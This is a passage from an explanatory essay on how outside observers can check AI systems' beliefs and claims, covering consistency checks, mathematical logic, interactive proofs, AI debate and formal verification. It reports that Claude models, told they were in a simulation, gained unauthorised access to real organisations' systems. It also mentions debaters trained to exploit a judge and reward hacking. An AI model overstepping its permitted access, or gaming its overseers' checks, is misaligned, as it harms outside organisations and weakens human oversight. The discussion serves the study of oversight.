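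In one experiment, the text said that a character agreed with one of two solutions to a mathematics problem, chosen at random. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. In another, the prompt asked whether political statements were factually correct, but almost all the methods produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. The methods were also about as confident about political value judgements, which have no agreed answer, as about mathematics.

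In a further test, methods had to rank malicious computer commands below safe ones after training on examples that were at least 99% safe. Only one method scored above 0.75, where 0.5 is chance. It scored 0.87 with the larger of two language models, and it had learned from correct labels for an easy task, comparing the sizes of numbers. Canavan and colleagues warn that label-free methods may fail without anyone noticing, because people most want to use them on questions where they have no correct answers to compare with.

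### Self-correction without outside feedback

If a model can label its own answers, it might also be able to review and correct them. There is some evidence that this works when most of its judgements are already good. When Wen and colleagues deliberately started their search with labels that were all wrong, the final accuracy fell only moderately. Without using any outside answers, the program revisited the early labels and changed those that fitted poorly with the others.

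The results of Tan and colleagues are less encouraging for self-consistent errors. One of their detectors asks the model whether its own answer is true and uses the probability the model gives to "true". Across four models and two sets of questions, this detector scored between 0.67 and 0.85 on errors that vary, but only between 0.53 (close to chance) and 0.75 on self-consistent errors. The models had some information about their self-consistent errors, so self-review can detect some of them, but they are much harder to find, and the review uses the same parameters that produced them.

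A model can also be better than chance at spotting its errors and still become less accurate by correcting itself. Suppose it gets 80 of 100 questions right and then reviews all its answers. If it fixes 30% of the wrong answers and spoils 10% of the right ones, it gains 6 and loses 8. Its score falls to 78, even though it is three times as likely to fix a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. A model that is usually right has many more correct answers to spoil than errors to fix, so self-correction helps only if it rarely changes right answers.

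Repeating the process does not help if the error affects every judgement. The relabelling method in Canavan's experiments repeats in this way, and it still sorted statements by political leaning when the prompt asked about facts. Each round used the previous round's labels as examples, so a mistake shared across those labels looked like a rule to follow.

### The errors that consistency checks find

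Consistency checks are still worth running. If a model gives two incompatible answers, we know at least one is wrong, even without knowing the right answer. In the tests by Tan and colleagues, the spread of meanings among repeated answers scored between 0.82 and 0.92 for all four models on errors that vary. The coherence test for taxi routes was also informative, although it pointed to the wrong cause. When Beckmann and colleagues made trips longer, the coherence score fell almost exactly in step with the rise in illegal moves.

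Such checks can find errors that vary between tries, but not errors a model repeats every time. Suppose two models each answer 97% of questions correctly on a single try. Model A gets the same 3% of questions wrong every time, while Model B has an independent 3% chance of error on each try at any question. If we ask every question five times and require all five answers to be right, A still scores 97%, but B scores 0.97⁵, or about 86%. B looks less reliable on this test, although the two are equally good for a user who gets only one answer per question.

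But taking the majority answer of five tries removes almost all of B's errors, raising its accuracy to about 99.97%, while A's stays at 97%. The gap between a model's accuracy on one try and the accuracy of its majority answer therefore measures the errors that repetition can expose. A model with no gap may be excellent, or it may repeat all its remaining errors on every try.

Asking the same question in different words can expose some of these fixed errors, because a model's answer may depend on the exact wording. The taxi experiment used a similar idea by reaching the same intersection along two routes. But a mistaken belief that affects every version in the same way will also pass this test.

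### Agents told that they are in a simulation

A false belief matters more when the model acts on it. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* described tests in which versions of its AI model Claude had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. A fourth case followed in September. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Anthropic's automated search of 141,000 test transcripts had missed it, and a wider search of 481 million transcripts found no others.

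According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the models' instructions described the setting as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the open internet. The models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards of Anthropic's released models, as is standard in such tests. Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR, which evaluates AI models, for an independent investigation of the incidents.

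The belief "this is a simulation" is hard to refute by looking for contradictions. A good simulation would contain realistic websites and companies, so an agent can explain any realistic detail as part of the test. Similarly, each time the waiting agent sees that its search hasn't stopped, it can suppose that the search will stop later. In both cases, the beliefs stay consistent however long the agent continues.

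Evidence can still count against the simulation belief if the agent weighs it properly. Suppose an agent is 99% sure that it is in a simulation, then notices five independent details that are each three times as likely in the real world. The odds in favour of a simulation fall from 99:1 to 99:243, a probability of about 29%. A second agent, which assumes that a simulation would contain such details just as often, stays at 99% however many it notices. Both agents are coherent. They differ in how realistic they expect simulations to be, and neither can settle that by checking whether its beliefs agree with each other.

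## What an outside observer can detect in principle

An outside observer can test an agent's beliefs against facts that the agent's reasoning did not produce. Suppose an agent reasons from PA plus one extra axiom S. The observer knows S and can list the agent's theorems, run any program and wait as long as necessary. Even so, some faults in the agent's theory are much harder to find than others.

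The ranks Π1, Π2 and Π3 measure how much harder. A never-claim (Π1) is true exactly when it is consistent with PA, so recognising which sentences are consistent with PA is at least as hard as recognising which never-claims are true. It is also no harder, because "S is consistent with PA" is itself a never-claim. The set of sentences consistent with PA is therefore Π1-complete. Boolos proved that the set of sentences 1-consistent with PA (those that leave PA Σ1-sound) is Π2-complete, and that the set of ω-consistent ones is Π3-complete. PA + S is sound exactly when S is true, and by Tarski's theorem the set of true sentences has no rank.

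| Fault in PA + S | What a method that works for every S can do |
|---|---|
| It is inconsistent | Find a contradiction in finite time |
| It proves a false eventually-claim | Settle on a false claim, but never show that it has settled |
| It is ω-inconsistent | Neither |
| It proves some false sentence | Neither |

An observer who searches systematically through the proofs from PA + S will eventually find a contradiction if there is one, but if PA + S is consistent, the observer will never learn from the search that it is.

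Putnam (1965), in *Trial and Error Predicates and the Solution to a Problem of Mostowski*, studied a weaker standard, under which the observer may revise a verdict finitely many times as long as the last one is correct. The observer need not know that it is the last. Consistency meets this standard with at most one revision, because the observer can start with "consistent" and switch to "inconsistent" only if a contradiction turns up.

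Σ1-soundness does not meet this standard. Putnam proved that a question meets it exactly when the question is both Σ2 and Π2, and Σ1-soundness is Π2-complete, so it is not Σ2. We can also show this directly. Suppose some method gave a series of verdicts, "sound" or "unsound", on every theory of the form PA + S, and always settled on the right one. We can then write a program D that applies this method to PA + S, where S is the sentence "after every step, D prints something later on". D can refer to its own text by the same construction that lets sentences refer to themselves. At each step, D prints a mark if the method's latest verdict is "unsound", and nothing otherwise.

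If the method settles on "unsound", D prints marks forever, so S is true and PA + S is sound. If the method settles on "sound", D prints nothing after some step, say step 500. PA + S is then unsound, because it proves the false claim that D prints a mark after step 500. The method is wrong in both cases, so it can avoid settling on a wrong verdict only by changing its verdict infinitely often.

An observer can list the eventually-claims that PA + S proves, run the corresponding programs in parallel, and at each moment name the earliest claim on the list whose program has not yet stopped. If any claim is false, the observer will eventually settle on the first false one and name it forever. If all are true, the program for each named claim eventually stops, and the observer moves on to a later claim. But an observer who has named the same claim for a million steps cannot tell whether it is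 false or its program is slow.

If an agent proves a false claim that some program eventually halts (Σ1-unsoundness), an observer who could tell whether any given program halts would find the error in finite time. But this observer would have the same difficulty detecting ω-inconsistency that an ordinary observer has detecting Σ1-unsoundness.

These results concern methods that must work for every S. An observer may still reach the right verdict on a particular theory, as anyone who accepts Gentzen's consistency proof for PA can do for the waiting agent's theory W. Dean and Naibo (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty*, discuss the same difference between general and particular problems in the search for proofs. They compare it to testing for prime numbers, where numbers of the form 2ᵐ − 1 have a quicker test of their own. The theories an observer meets may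 likewise be easier or harder to judge than the general case.

### Supplying a true never-claim

The observer can expose a false eventually-claim by adding a suitable true never-claim to the agent's axioms, which makes them inconsistent. Boolos's first theorem states that S is 1-consistent with PA exactly when PA + S remains consistent no matter which true never-claim is added.

PA + S contradicts a true never-claim exactly when it proves the negation of that claim, which is a false eventually-claim. Since 1-consistency is the same as Σ1-soundness, PA + S is 1-consistent exactly when it contradicts no true never-claim.

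An observer can expose W by supplying Con(PA), which W's extra axiom denies. Con(PA) does not expose U (PA + ¬Con(ZFC)), because PA cannot prove that Con(PA) implies Con(ZFC). Supplying Con(ZFC) exposes both theories, because PA can prove that Con(ZFC) implies Con(PA).

An observer needs more complex true sentences to expose more complex errors. Salehi and Seraji state that a theory that includes Q is Σn-sound exactly when it is consistent with all the true Πn sentences. The agent that accepts IΣ1 but denies one instance of induction is Σ1-sound, so no true never-claim (Π1 sentence) contradicts its theory. To expose its error, the observer has to supply the instance of induction it denies or another true sentence more complex than a never-claim.

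The observer must know from elsewhere that the supplied claim is true. Never-claims that contradict the agent's theory are easy to find, because they are the negations of the eventually-claims it proves. But a false never-claim also contradicts a sound theory, which can prove that the counterexample exists. A contradiction therefore shows only that either the observer's claim is false or the agent's theory is not Σ1-sound. A search will find the counterexample if the observer is wrong, but it will never end if the observer is right, so the agent can keep insisting that a counterexample will turn up.

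### Asking for a number

The observer can also ask the agent to be more specific. Suppose they ask the waiting agent whether its search for a contradiction in PA will stop. The agent says yes and gives its one-line proof. When the observer asks whether the search will stop by step 1,000, the agent works through those steps and says no. It gives the same answer for a million steps, a billion, and every other number the observer names.

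The observer then asks at which step the search will stop. The agent answers that it is the step whose number is the smallest code of a proof of 0 = 1 in PA. W proves this if step n tests the number n. Finally, the observer asks for that number in digits. To find the digits, the agent has to run the search itself, so it never replies.

A consistent agent is always right about what a program does by a given step. An observer who accepts only claims with explicit deadlines therefore needs the agent to be consistent, but not Σ1-sound. This rule can also save time, since a short proof may show what the program will do by the deadline long before the program reaches it.

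An agent's failure to give a deadline does not show that its claim that a program halts is false. If the program halts, there is a proof that it halts by some explicit deadline, but the agent may need a long time to find that proof.

The deadline must also be in a form that the observer can see has a value. W proves that exactly one number fits the waiting agent's description, "smallest code of a proof of 0 = 1", but no ordinary number fits it. An expression such as 10¹⁰⁰ is harmless because the multiplication will clearly finish. If the agent instead says "by step f(10)", where f is some program, its belief that f(10) has a value is another eventually-claim, and the observer should ask for a deadline for that computation as well.

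Some true claims that a proof exists could never be tested by waiting for the proof, because even the shortest one is too long. Dean and Naibo mention a 1971 theorem of Rohit Parikh's that PA can have a short proof that a sentence is provable even though every proof of the sentence itself is astronomically long. For example, let G be the sentence "G has no proof in PA with fewer than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols". PA can quickly prove that G is provable. If G has a proof that short, then it is provable. If it does not, we could prove G in PA by checking every shorter text and finding no proof of G.

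Because PA is consistent, only the second case is possible. A short proof of G would make G false, and a consistent theory of this kind proves no false statement that a finite check can settle. So a program that searches for a proof of G will halt, but not within any observer's lifetime. The agent can prove that the program halts in about a page, and can write an upper bound on its running time as a tower of exponents.

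If an agent claims that a program halts by a step too large for anyone to reach, an observer can rely only on the agent's consistency, which is also hard to test. Suppose the program never halts and the agent holds the claim as an axiom. The agent's theory is then inconsistent, because Peano arithmetic (PA) can refute the axiom by working through every step. But unless there is a much shorter refutation, the proof of the contradiction is too long for anyone to find.

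No single function that PA can prove computable for every input gives a time limit for every true claim that a search will stop. Jeff Paris and Leo Harrington modified Frank Ramsey's theorem about colourings, which states that any large enough set contains a certain kind of pattern. For each pattern, a program can search for a size that is large enough, and the search always stops. These sizes grow faster than any function that PA can prove computable for every input. Boolos notes that the modified theorem is equivalent, in PA, to the statement that PA is 1-consistent. PA therefore cannot prove that all of these searches stop, although they all do.

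### Judging from a stronger theory

An observer who reasons in ZFC can prove that PA is sound, and therefore that W's extra axiom is false. The same observer cannot refute U's extra axiom, because that would require proving ZFC's consistency within ZFC. An observer who adds to ZFC the axiom that a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists can prove Con(ZFC) and reject U as well. But each conclusion depends on the observer's own theory, which is stronger than the one under examination and no easier to check.

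The observer's theory may also be consistent but unsound. For example, an observer who reasons in ZFC + ¬Con(ZFC) correctly proves that PA is sound and that W is not, but also proves the false claim that U is sound. The observer's correct results about PA and W do not reveal the mistake about U. A third party could catch it only by using yet another theory, or by knowing in some other way that ZFC is consistent.

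In the comments on *What Alan T. did for his PhD*, a 2011 blog post, Aaronson accepts this limit. Someone who already believes that PA is sound must also accept Con(PA), then the consistency of PA + Con(PA), and so on. These stronger theories let that person prove more, but they give someone who doubts that PA is sound no new reason to believe it.

### Adding consistency statements without end

In his doctoral work of the late 1930s, Alan Turing asked how far one could get by repeating this step. The series starts with PA, and each later finite stage adds the statement that the previous theory is consistent. Stage ω combines all the finite stages, and stage ω + 1 adds the statement that the theory at stage ω is consistent. Logicians call the stage numbers ordinals and such a series of theories a progression.

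Turing showed that for every true never-claim, some version of the theory at stage ω + 1 proves it, which seems to solve the observer's problem. The theory has different versions at that stage because the statement that a theory is consistent refers to its axioms through a program that lists them, and different programs can list the same axioms.

A simpler case shows the trick. Let M be a program that never halts. Let a second program list the axioms of PA while it runs M, and add the axiom 0 = 1 if M ever halts. Since M never does, the list contains exactly the axioms of PA. But PA can prove that if the listed theory is consistent, M never halts. Adding to PA the statement that the listed theory is consistent therefore yields a proof that M never halts. The proof is worthless to anyone who doubts that M never halts, because they would already have to know this to tell whether the list was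 PA or an inconsistent theory.

Turing's progression adds only consistency statements, so he needed a subtler list. In Aaronson's version of the proof, if M ever halts, the listing program adds the statement that its own list is consistent. By Gödel's second theorem, this addition would make the list inconsistent. The method needs an infinite list of consistency statements to conceal the addition, so it first works at stage ω. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing's and Feferman's Results on Recursive Progressions* points out that the earlier consistency statements play no part in proving that M never halts.

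In *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals*, Turing recognised this and wrote that the completeness theorem "as usual is of no value". He distinguished ingenuity, which finds a proof by following rules, from intuition, which in his systems recognises that a formula really describes an ordinal. The progressions make explicit where intuition is used, but they still require it. Turing also considered it "most unsound" to rely on a progression built on one particular system, because nobody knew whether all the relevant theorems of that system were true.

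Besides consistency, Turing considered adding the theory's reflection principle at each stage. Its instances have the form "if φ is provable, then φ", and they yield nothing beyond what follows from PA and the true never-claims. If φ is not provable at the previous stage, the statement that it is not provable is a true never-claim, and the instance follows from it. If φ is provable at that stage, φ already follows from PA and true never-claims, and so does the instance. Such a progression therefore never contradicts an agent whose theory includes PA and is Σ1-sound, whatever more complex falsehoods the agent believes.

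Solomon Feferman proved in 1962 that a slightly stronger principle removes this ceiling. Like the trust axiom for successors, the principle contains a variable: "for every number n, if φ(n) is provable, then φ(n)". With this principle, every true sentence of arithmetic is provable at some stage of a suitable version. In *Feferman's completeness theorem*, Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger (2024) found how many stages are needed when any computable ordering may number them. A progression of length ω + 1 is enough to prove any true Π3 sentence, but for some true Π2 sentence no progression of length ω or less is enough.

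Feferman's theorem helps the observer no more than Turing's does. The observer has to choose the right description of the ordinal for each true sentence, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, recognising a suitable description is at least as hard as recognising that the sentence is true. If the description does not describe an ordinal, the resulting theories may be inconsistent. No single description works for all sentences, because the resulting theory would prove every true never-claim, which no consistent theory with a mechanical list of axioms can do.

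Perhaps observers could avoid the tricks by using only natural descriptions and natural theories. *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (Walsh, 2021) describes some evidence that makes this attractive. The theories that mathematicians have actually proposed, from weak arithmetic to strong extensions of ZFC, can be ranked in a single order by strength, and the set theorist John Steel observed that the natural theories he knew did not diverge in what they prove about numbers. All known exceptions to this ordering come from self-reference and similar devices. Agreement among theories with different motivations gives an observer some reason to trust them over something like W. But nobody has a precise definition of "natural", and natural theories could still share a false assumption.

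### What data can verify, refute or settle

People who study the world face limits of the same form. *Epistemology, Reliable Inquiry and Topology* (Schulte and Juhl, 1996) explains Kevin Kelly's framework, in which an inquirer receives an endless sequence of observations. A hypothesis is verifiable if finitely many observations are enough to establish it whenever it is true, and refutable if finitely many are enough to rule it out whenever it is false.

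| Hypothesis about the world | Matching claim about a program | What finite data can do |
|---|---|---|
| Some swan is not white. | The program halts. | Verify it |
| All swans are white. | The program never halts. | Refute it |
| There are only finitely many kinds of elementary particle. | After some step, the program prints nothing more. | Neither |

The waiting agent's belief that its search will stop is in the first row. Observation could verify the belief but could never refute it.

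An inquirer may still settle on the truth without being certain of it. An ornithologist who believes all swans are white until a non-white one appears will change their mind at most once and end up right. E. Mark Gold made this idea precise in 1967. As *Learning Algorithms in the Limit* (2025) restates it, a learner succeeds if it makes only finitely many mistakes before settling on the correct hypothesis, no matter which hypothesis in a given class is true or how the data arrive.

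The particle hypothesis does not allow even this. A world could produce a new particle whenever the physicist's latest guess is "finitely many", and none whenever it is "infinitely many". If the physicist ever settled on an answer in that world, it would be wrong. The program D makes the observer's verdicts on Σ1-soundness fail in the same way.

Carnegie Mellon University's *Computational Epistemology*, a page on Kelly's research programme, compares the halting problem with David Hume's problem of induction. Both "this computation will never halt" and "bread will never cease to nourish" can be refuted but not verified. The main difference is that we can produce the data ourselves by running the computation. In *Uncomputability*, Kelly (2003) therefore recommends treating problems that no program can solve as endless inquiries, which may reach the truth without any indication that they have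 done so.

An agent could apply this advice by assuming that a program will run forever unless it has seen the program stop. It would make at most one mistake about each program and would eventually be right about each one, although it could never be sure which of its current beliefs were final.

Keeping a belief until the evidence contradicts it works for the ornithologist only because "all swans are white" is refutable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* gives an example where this policy fails. Suppose we know that either all but finitely many swans are white or all but finitely many are black. Someone who starts with the first hypothesis can dismiss every black swan as one more exception, even if every swan from then on is black. A better rule is to switch whenever more than 70% of the swans seen so far have the other colour. Someone who follows this rule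 always settles on the right answer eventually, even though no observation ever contradicts either hypothesis.

The 70% rule relies on knowing beforehand that one of the two hypotheses is true. Similar knowledge would help an observer judge an agent. If the observer knew that the agent's theory was either sound or proved its own inconsistency, they could call it sound until such a proof appeared, and would change their mind at most once. This assumption excludes agents like the one that reasons from U, so the observer would need some reason to think that the agent was not of that kind.

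## Outside checks on AI systems

An observer can often learn something useful about an AI system by checking one answer, program or forecast, without judging a whole theory. Every such check depends on assumptions it does not test, and the people who rely on it need to know what those assumptions are.

### Interactive proofs

An interactive proof lets a weak computer check a much stronger computer's claim. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced interactive proofs in the 1980s. A prover with unlimited computing power tries to convince a verifier, which must work quickly and can make random choices. *Security, Fault Tolerance, and Communication Complexity in Distributed Systems* (2021) gives two requirements, completeness and soundness. Completeness means that an honest prover convinces the verifier of a true claim with high probability. Soundness means that the verifier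 rejects a false claim with high probability, whatever the prover does. Here "sound" describes a way of checking claims rather than a theory, and allows a small chance of error.

The sum-check protocol, a standard example, lets a verifier check a sum without adding up its terms. *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* (2024) formalises it in the proof checker Isabelle. For example, the polynomial g(x, y) = x + 2y has the values 0, 2, 1 and 3 when x and y are each 0 or 1, and these sum to 6. Here the protocol does its arithmetic modulo 101, so numbers wrap round from 100 to 0. The verifier can therefore ask about 101 values of each variable, not just 0 and 1.

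Suppose a prover claims that the sum is 7.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| The prover sends 3x + 2. | Its values at x = 0 and x = 1 are 2 and 5. They sum to 7, as claimed. |
| The verifier picks x = 5 at random. | 3x + 2 gives 17, which the prover must now defend. |
| The prover sends 7y + 5. | Its values at y = 0 and y = 1 are 5 and 12. They sum to 17, as required. |
| The verifier picks y = 4 at random. | 7y + 5 gives 33, which should equal g(5, 4). |
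| The verifier works out g(5, 4) itself. | 5 + 2 × 4 is 13, not 33, so the verifier rejects the claim. |

The first polynomial should have been g(x, 0) + g(x, 1), which is 2x + 2. But the values of 2x + 2 at 0 and 1 sum to 6, so a prover that has claimed 7 must send a different polynomial. At x = 5 the right answer is 12 and the prover has to defend 17, so it lies again, sending 7y + 5 when the true polynomial is 2y + 5. Each lie is consistent with the one before, so a verifier that only compared the prover's messages with each other would accept them all.

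The prover can avoid detection only if a random choice hides its false claim. Two different polynomials of degree 1 agree at no more than one value, which for 3x + 2 and 2x + 2 is x = 0. If the verifier had picked 0, which had a 1/101 chance, the prover's next claim would have been true, and it could have answered honestly from then on. The second round gives the prover another chance of at most 1/101, so it avoids detection with probability at most 2/101, or about 2%. This bound holds for any polynomials the prover might send, provided the verifier rejects any of degree higher than 1. Five runs with fresh random choices reduce the bound to about 3 in a billion.

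The protocol saves no work with two variables, but with 100 the sum has 2¹⁰⁰ terms, and the verifier still needs only 100 rounds and one evaluation of g.

The verifier's choices have to be unpredictable. If the prover had known that x would be 5, it could have sent 58x + 25. Its values at 0 and 1 are 25 and 83, which sum to 108, or 7 modulo 101. At x = 5 it gives 315, or 12 modulo 101, which is the right answer, so the prover could have told the truth for the rest of the exchange and the verifier would have accepted its false claim. *iSMC* (2026), which describes a program that checks system designs and certifies its verdicts interactively, notes that interaction adds power only if the verifier is probabilistic. A prover that can predict every question could write down all its answers in advance.

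Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that interactive proofs exist for every problem in PSPACE, as *State of the Art Report* (2023) recounts. A problem is in PSPACE if a computer can solve it with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the question, however long that takes. The method does not cover the claim that a program with no memory limit never halts. The verifier also has to trust its own arithmetic and source of randomness, and somebody has to check that the formal problem given to the verifier expresses the question they care about.

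### Models that prove each answer

In 2024, Amit and co-authors proposed self-proving models, which are trained to prove each answer correct to a fixed, hand-written verifier. For example, a model asked for the greatest common divisor of 212 and 159 can answer 53 and add that 53 = 1 × 212 − 1 × 159. The verifier confirms the equation and checks that 53 divides both numbers. Any number that divides both 212 and 159 also divides their difference, 53, so no common divisor is larger.

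*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) requires soundness to hold against every prover, so the verifier still rejects wrong answers if the model's training has gone badly. The model's ability to convince the verifier of right answers holds only on average over typical questions. A test score is also an average, so a user of a model that scores 99% doesn't know whether today's answer is in the other 1%, whereas an accepted proof supports that particular answer.

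For most questions people ask language models, nobody has written a verifier of this kind. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) trains the verifier as well as the prover, which could extend the method to more tasks. But then the guarantee depends on whether the trained verifier has learned to reject false claims, and users have to check this separately.

A person can also act as the verifier. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, classical theory treats the verifier as an algorithm that carries out every check exactly, but people don't always do this. If a person skips the last calculation in the sum-check protocol one time in ten, a lying prover succeeds at least 10% of the time, however large the modulus.

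### Debate between models

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018 having two AI models argue for opposing answers in front of a human judge. The earlier sum shows why an opponent might help. One debater claims that the four values of g sum to 7. The rules require it to split this claim, so it gives 3 as the sum of the values with x = 0 and 4 as the sum of those with x = 1. The first figure should be 2, so the opponent challenges it. The first debater then splits 3 into g(0, 0) = 1 and g(0, 1) = 2, and the opponent challenges g(0, 0). The judge works out that g(0, 0) is 0, which refutes the original claim.

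With 100 variables, 100 challenges would settle a sum of 2¹⁰⁰ terms. Debate needs no random choices here, because the judge relies on an opponent that can tell which half of a claim is false and is willing to point it out. *The Oversight Game* (2025) restates the original theorem that debate with optimal play can answer any question in PSPACE, even if the judge can do only a polynomial amount of work.

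Real debaters do not play optimally, so a dishonest one can give an obfuscated argument, a long series of steps with a mistake that its opponent cannot locate. Brown-Cohen and co-authors designed prover-estimator debate in 2025 to prevent this. One model breaks a claim into smaller claims, and the other estimates how likely each is to be true. The method works for stable problems, roughly those where small errors in these estimates do not change the answer. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) presents a simpler protocol for the same class of problems, with a guarantee that meets the stricter standard of the original proposal.

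Such theorems apply only to questions of a suitable form. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) observes that research in this area usually places the right answer at some level of the polynomial hierarchy, a ranking much like that of Σ and Π sentences, except that "some" and "every" must range over short objects. Applying the theorems to questions about what people want assumes that those questions have this form.

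Experiments on debate have given mixed results. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) report that earlier studies found a benefit when the debaters could see a text that the judge could not. Without this advantage, debate did not consistently improve on the judge's own answer.

Carro and colleagues tested debate on 100 pairs of statements about ten scientific and technological topics. One statement in each pair was true, and two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each argued for a different one. About half the judges began with a false belief about the general topic, for example that supersonic aircraft had never existed. For comparison, other judges questioned a single model that argued for an assigned answer, a procedure called consultancy. The table shows how often judges chose the true statement.

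| Judge and procedure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| One person, debate | 41% | 58% |
| One person, consultancy | 51% | 49% |
| Several people, debate and a weighted vote | 46% | 65% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 85% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85% | 79% |

Debate clearly helped the human judges, but individuals still chose the false statement 42% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The figures for the two AI judges come from tests in which the researchers gave them no prior belief. Only GPT-5.2's change was statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Carro and colleagues also say the benefit carried over to related questions, where human accuracy rose from 51% to 58%, but this is weak evidence because chance could easily produce that difference (p = 1.0).

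Adding more AI judges did not significantly improve accuracy. When panels of identical models discussed the case, outnumbered judges gave up right answers more often than they corrected wrong ones. In panels of different models, the pattern reversed.

Debate can also be used to train models. Carro and colleagues describe a 2026 study in which training against a weaker AI judge raised accuracy on mathematical problems, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Another study found that debate training reduced reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended. In all these cases, the judge compares one model's argument with another's. If both debaters are copies of one model and share a false belief, neither has a reason to challenge it.

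### What a proof checker settles

A proof checker such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle tests every line of a proof, so the proof's author need not be reliable. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it does no harm if a language model writes nonsense, because the checker rejects it and the model has to try again.

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* presented the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem. Claude wrote the 13-million-line proof in 11 days, largely on its own. The theorem fits on one line: no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. A mathematician can confirm that the formal statement matches the theorem and leave the proof to the checker.

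Statements about software are much longer. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) proved security properties of the code behind the messaging service Signal. Their AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which depend on about 26,000 lines that define the desired properties and describe how the processor behaves. The proof checker cannot check whether those 26,000 lines match what people meant or how the processor works. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that writing definitions and theorem statements that people could audit took more human effort than any other part of the project.

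*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three research systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, that keep copies of data on several computers. All three had machine-checked proofs, but the researchers found 16 bugs. The proofs had still worked where they applied. The researchers found no bugs in the protocols that keep the copies in agreement, although these are notoriously hard to get right and the search lasted more than eight months.

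Eleven of the bugs involved the layer that connects the verified code to the network and disk. Chapar's proof, for instance, was valid but had one false premise, as did the waiting agent's reasoning. The proof assumed a reliable network, but Chapar's servers communicated by a method that can lose or duplicate messages, so a duplicate of an old update could overwrite newer data.

Two bugs were in the specifications, the formal descriptions of what the systems had to do. IronFleet's server ignored repeated copies of a request, so that no request took effect twice. The researchers changed seven lines to switch this feature off, and the system still passed verification because its specification did not mention the feature. The theorem was true but left out something users would expect. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission and did not count the feature as part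 of the guarantee. The other bug, in a program that used Chapar, was simpler. The program was supposed to check that a photo was present whenever a post announced it, but it checked for the post instead, so the check always succeeded.

The other three bugs were in the verification tools, and two of them could make IronFleet's tools approve incorrect programs. Having a checker verify itself does not remove this risk. *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* (2016) notes that an error in a self-verifying program could cause it to wrongly certify itself.

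Fonseca and colleagues propose testing specifications externally, by breaking the program on purpose and seeing whether verification fails. If verification still succeeds, the specification may be missing something. Their testing tools, which also duplicate messages and simulate disk errors, detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

The same problems occur in software that people use. Symbolic Software (2026) criticised the developers of libcrux, a formally verified cryptographic library, over a bug that made it produce wrong outputs. The developers said the bug was in an internal component below the main library. Symbolic Software accepts that this is technically accurate but objects that it makes no difference to anyone whose systems were affected.

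### Proofs about 123 software libraries

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), published in October, announced proofs about 123 open-source libraries. The project, a collaboration with the company Theorem, started from existing fuzz tests, which run a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to see whether it crashes. Claude turned these tests into proofs that cover every input up to a size limit, and Rocq checked them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives the scope:

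- The proofs cover 239 entry points, the places where fuzz tests call the libraries, and not every way of using them.
- They apply to inputs under 64 MB.
- They show that the test program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check.
- They concern compiled programs for RISC-V, a type of processor, that run as a single thread with a fixed amount of memory.
- They rely on a model of how the processor and the Linux operating system behave.

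A library with such a proof could still compute the wrong answer, or crash when a program uses it in a way the proof doesn't cover. In some cases, Claude had to repair bugs first, so the proof applies to the repaired version.

Within that scope, the result is much stronger than any number of fuzz tests. Rocq's logic only has to be consistent for the result to be true of the modelled machine, because "No such input ever causes a crash" is a never-claim. Whether it is true of an actual computer depends on how accurately the model describes that computer.

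Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, argues that people should say which properties of a program have been proved instead of calling it "formally verified". Anthropic proved properties of compiled code, which removes the need to trust the compiler, but Keles considers the remaining assumptions about the machine and Linux very large. Bhargavan (2026), in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, likewise recommends stating what a proof covers, which specification it uses and what it assumes. This advice seems right, and more important now that AI can produce proofs faster than people can review the definitions behind them.

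Attempting a proof can also expose errors that ordinary review misses. The software company Category Labs proved that any transaction its blockchain network accepts can pay at least its processing fees. Backlist's *AI-assisted formal verification of real C++ in the Monad execution client* (2026) quotes the company as saying that leading models often missed bugs when reviewing code but found them when asked to construct proofs about it. A proof checker rejects a proof that skips a step, even if the step looks so plausible that a reviewer might not examine it.

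### Changes that must carry proofs

The same method can limit how a program changes itself. Amin describes a system with three parts: the program that may change, a proposer that suggests changes and supplies evidence for them, and a small trusted gate that checks the evidence. The proposer can be a language model, because the system does not rely on the proposer being honest or skilled.

In Amin's example, the changing program is an interpreter, and the programs it runs can alter its rules. A gate allows an alteration only with a proof in Lean that it is a conservative extension, meaning that everything that worked before still gives the same result. The gate allows a rule that makes (2 3 4), which puts a number where a function should be, evaluate to 2 × 3 × 4, or 24. The expression (+ 1 2) still gives 3. The gate blocks a rule that would double every numerical result, because no proof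 exists that it preserves earlier results.

Amin's gate examines each change as it comes up. This requires less foresight than Fallenstein and Soares's agents needed, since those agents had to know beforehand that whatever their successors proved would be true. A gate one level higher can approve changes to the rules for accepting changes, but the proof checker stays the same and people have to trust it.

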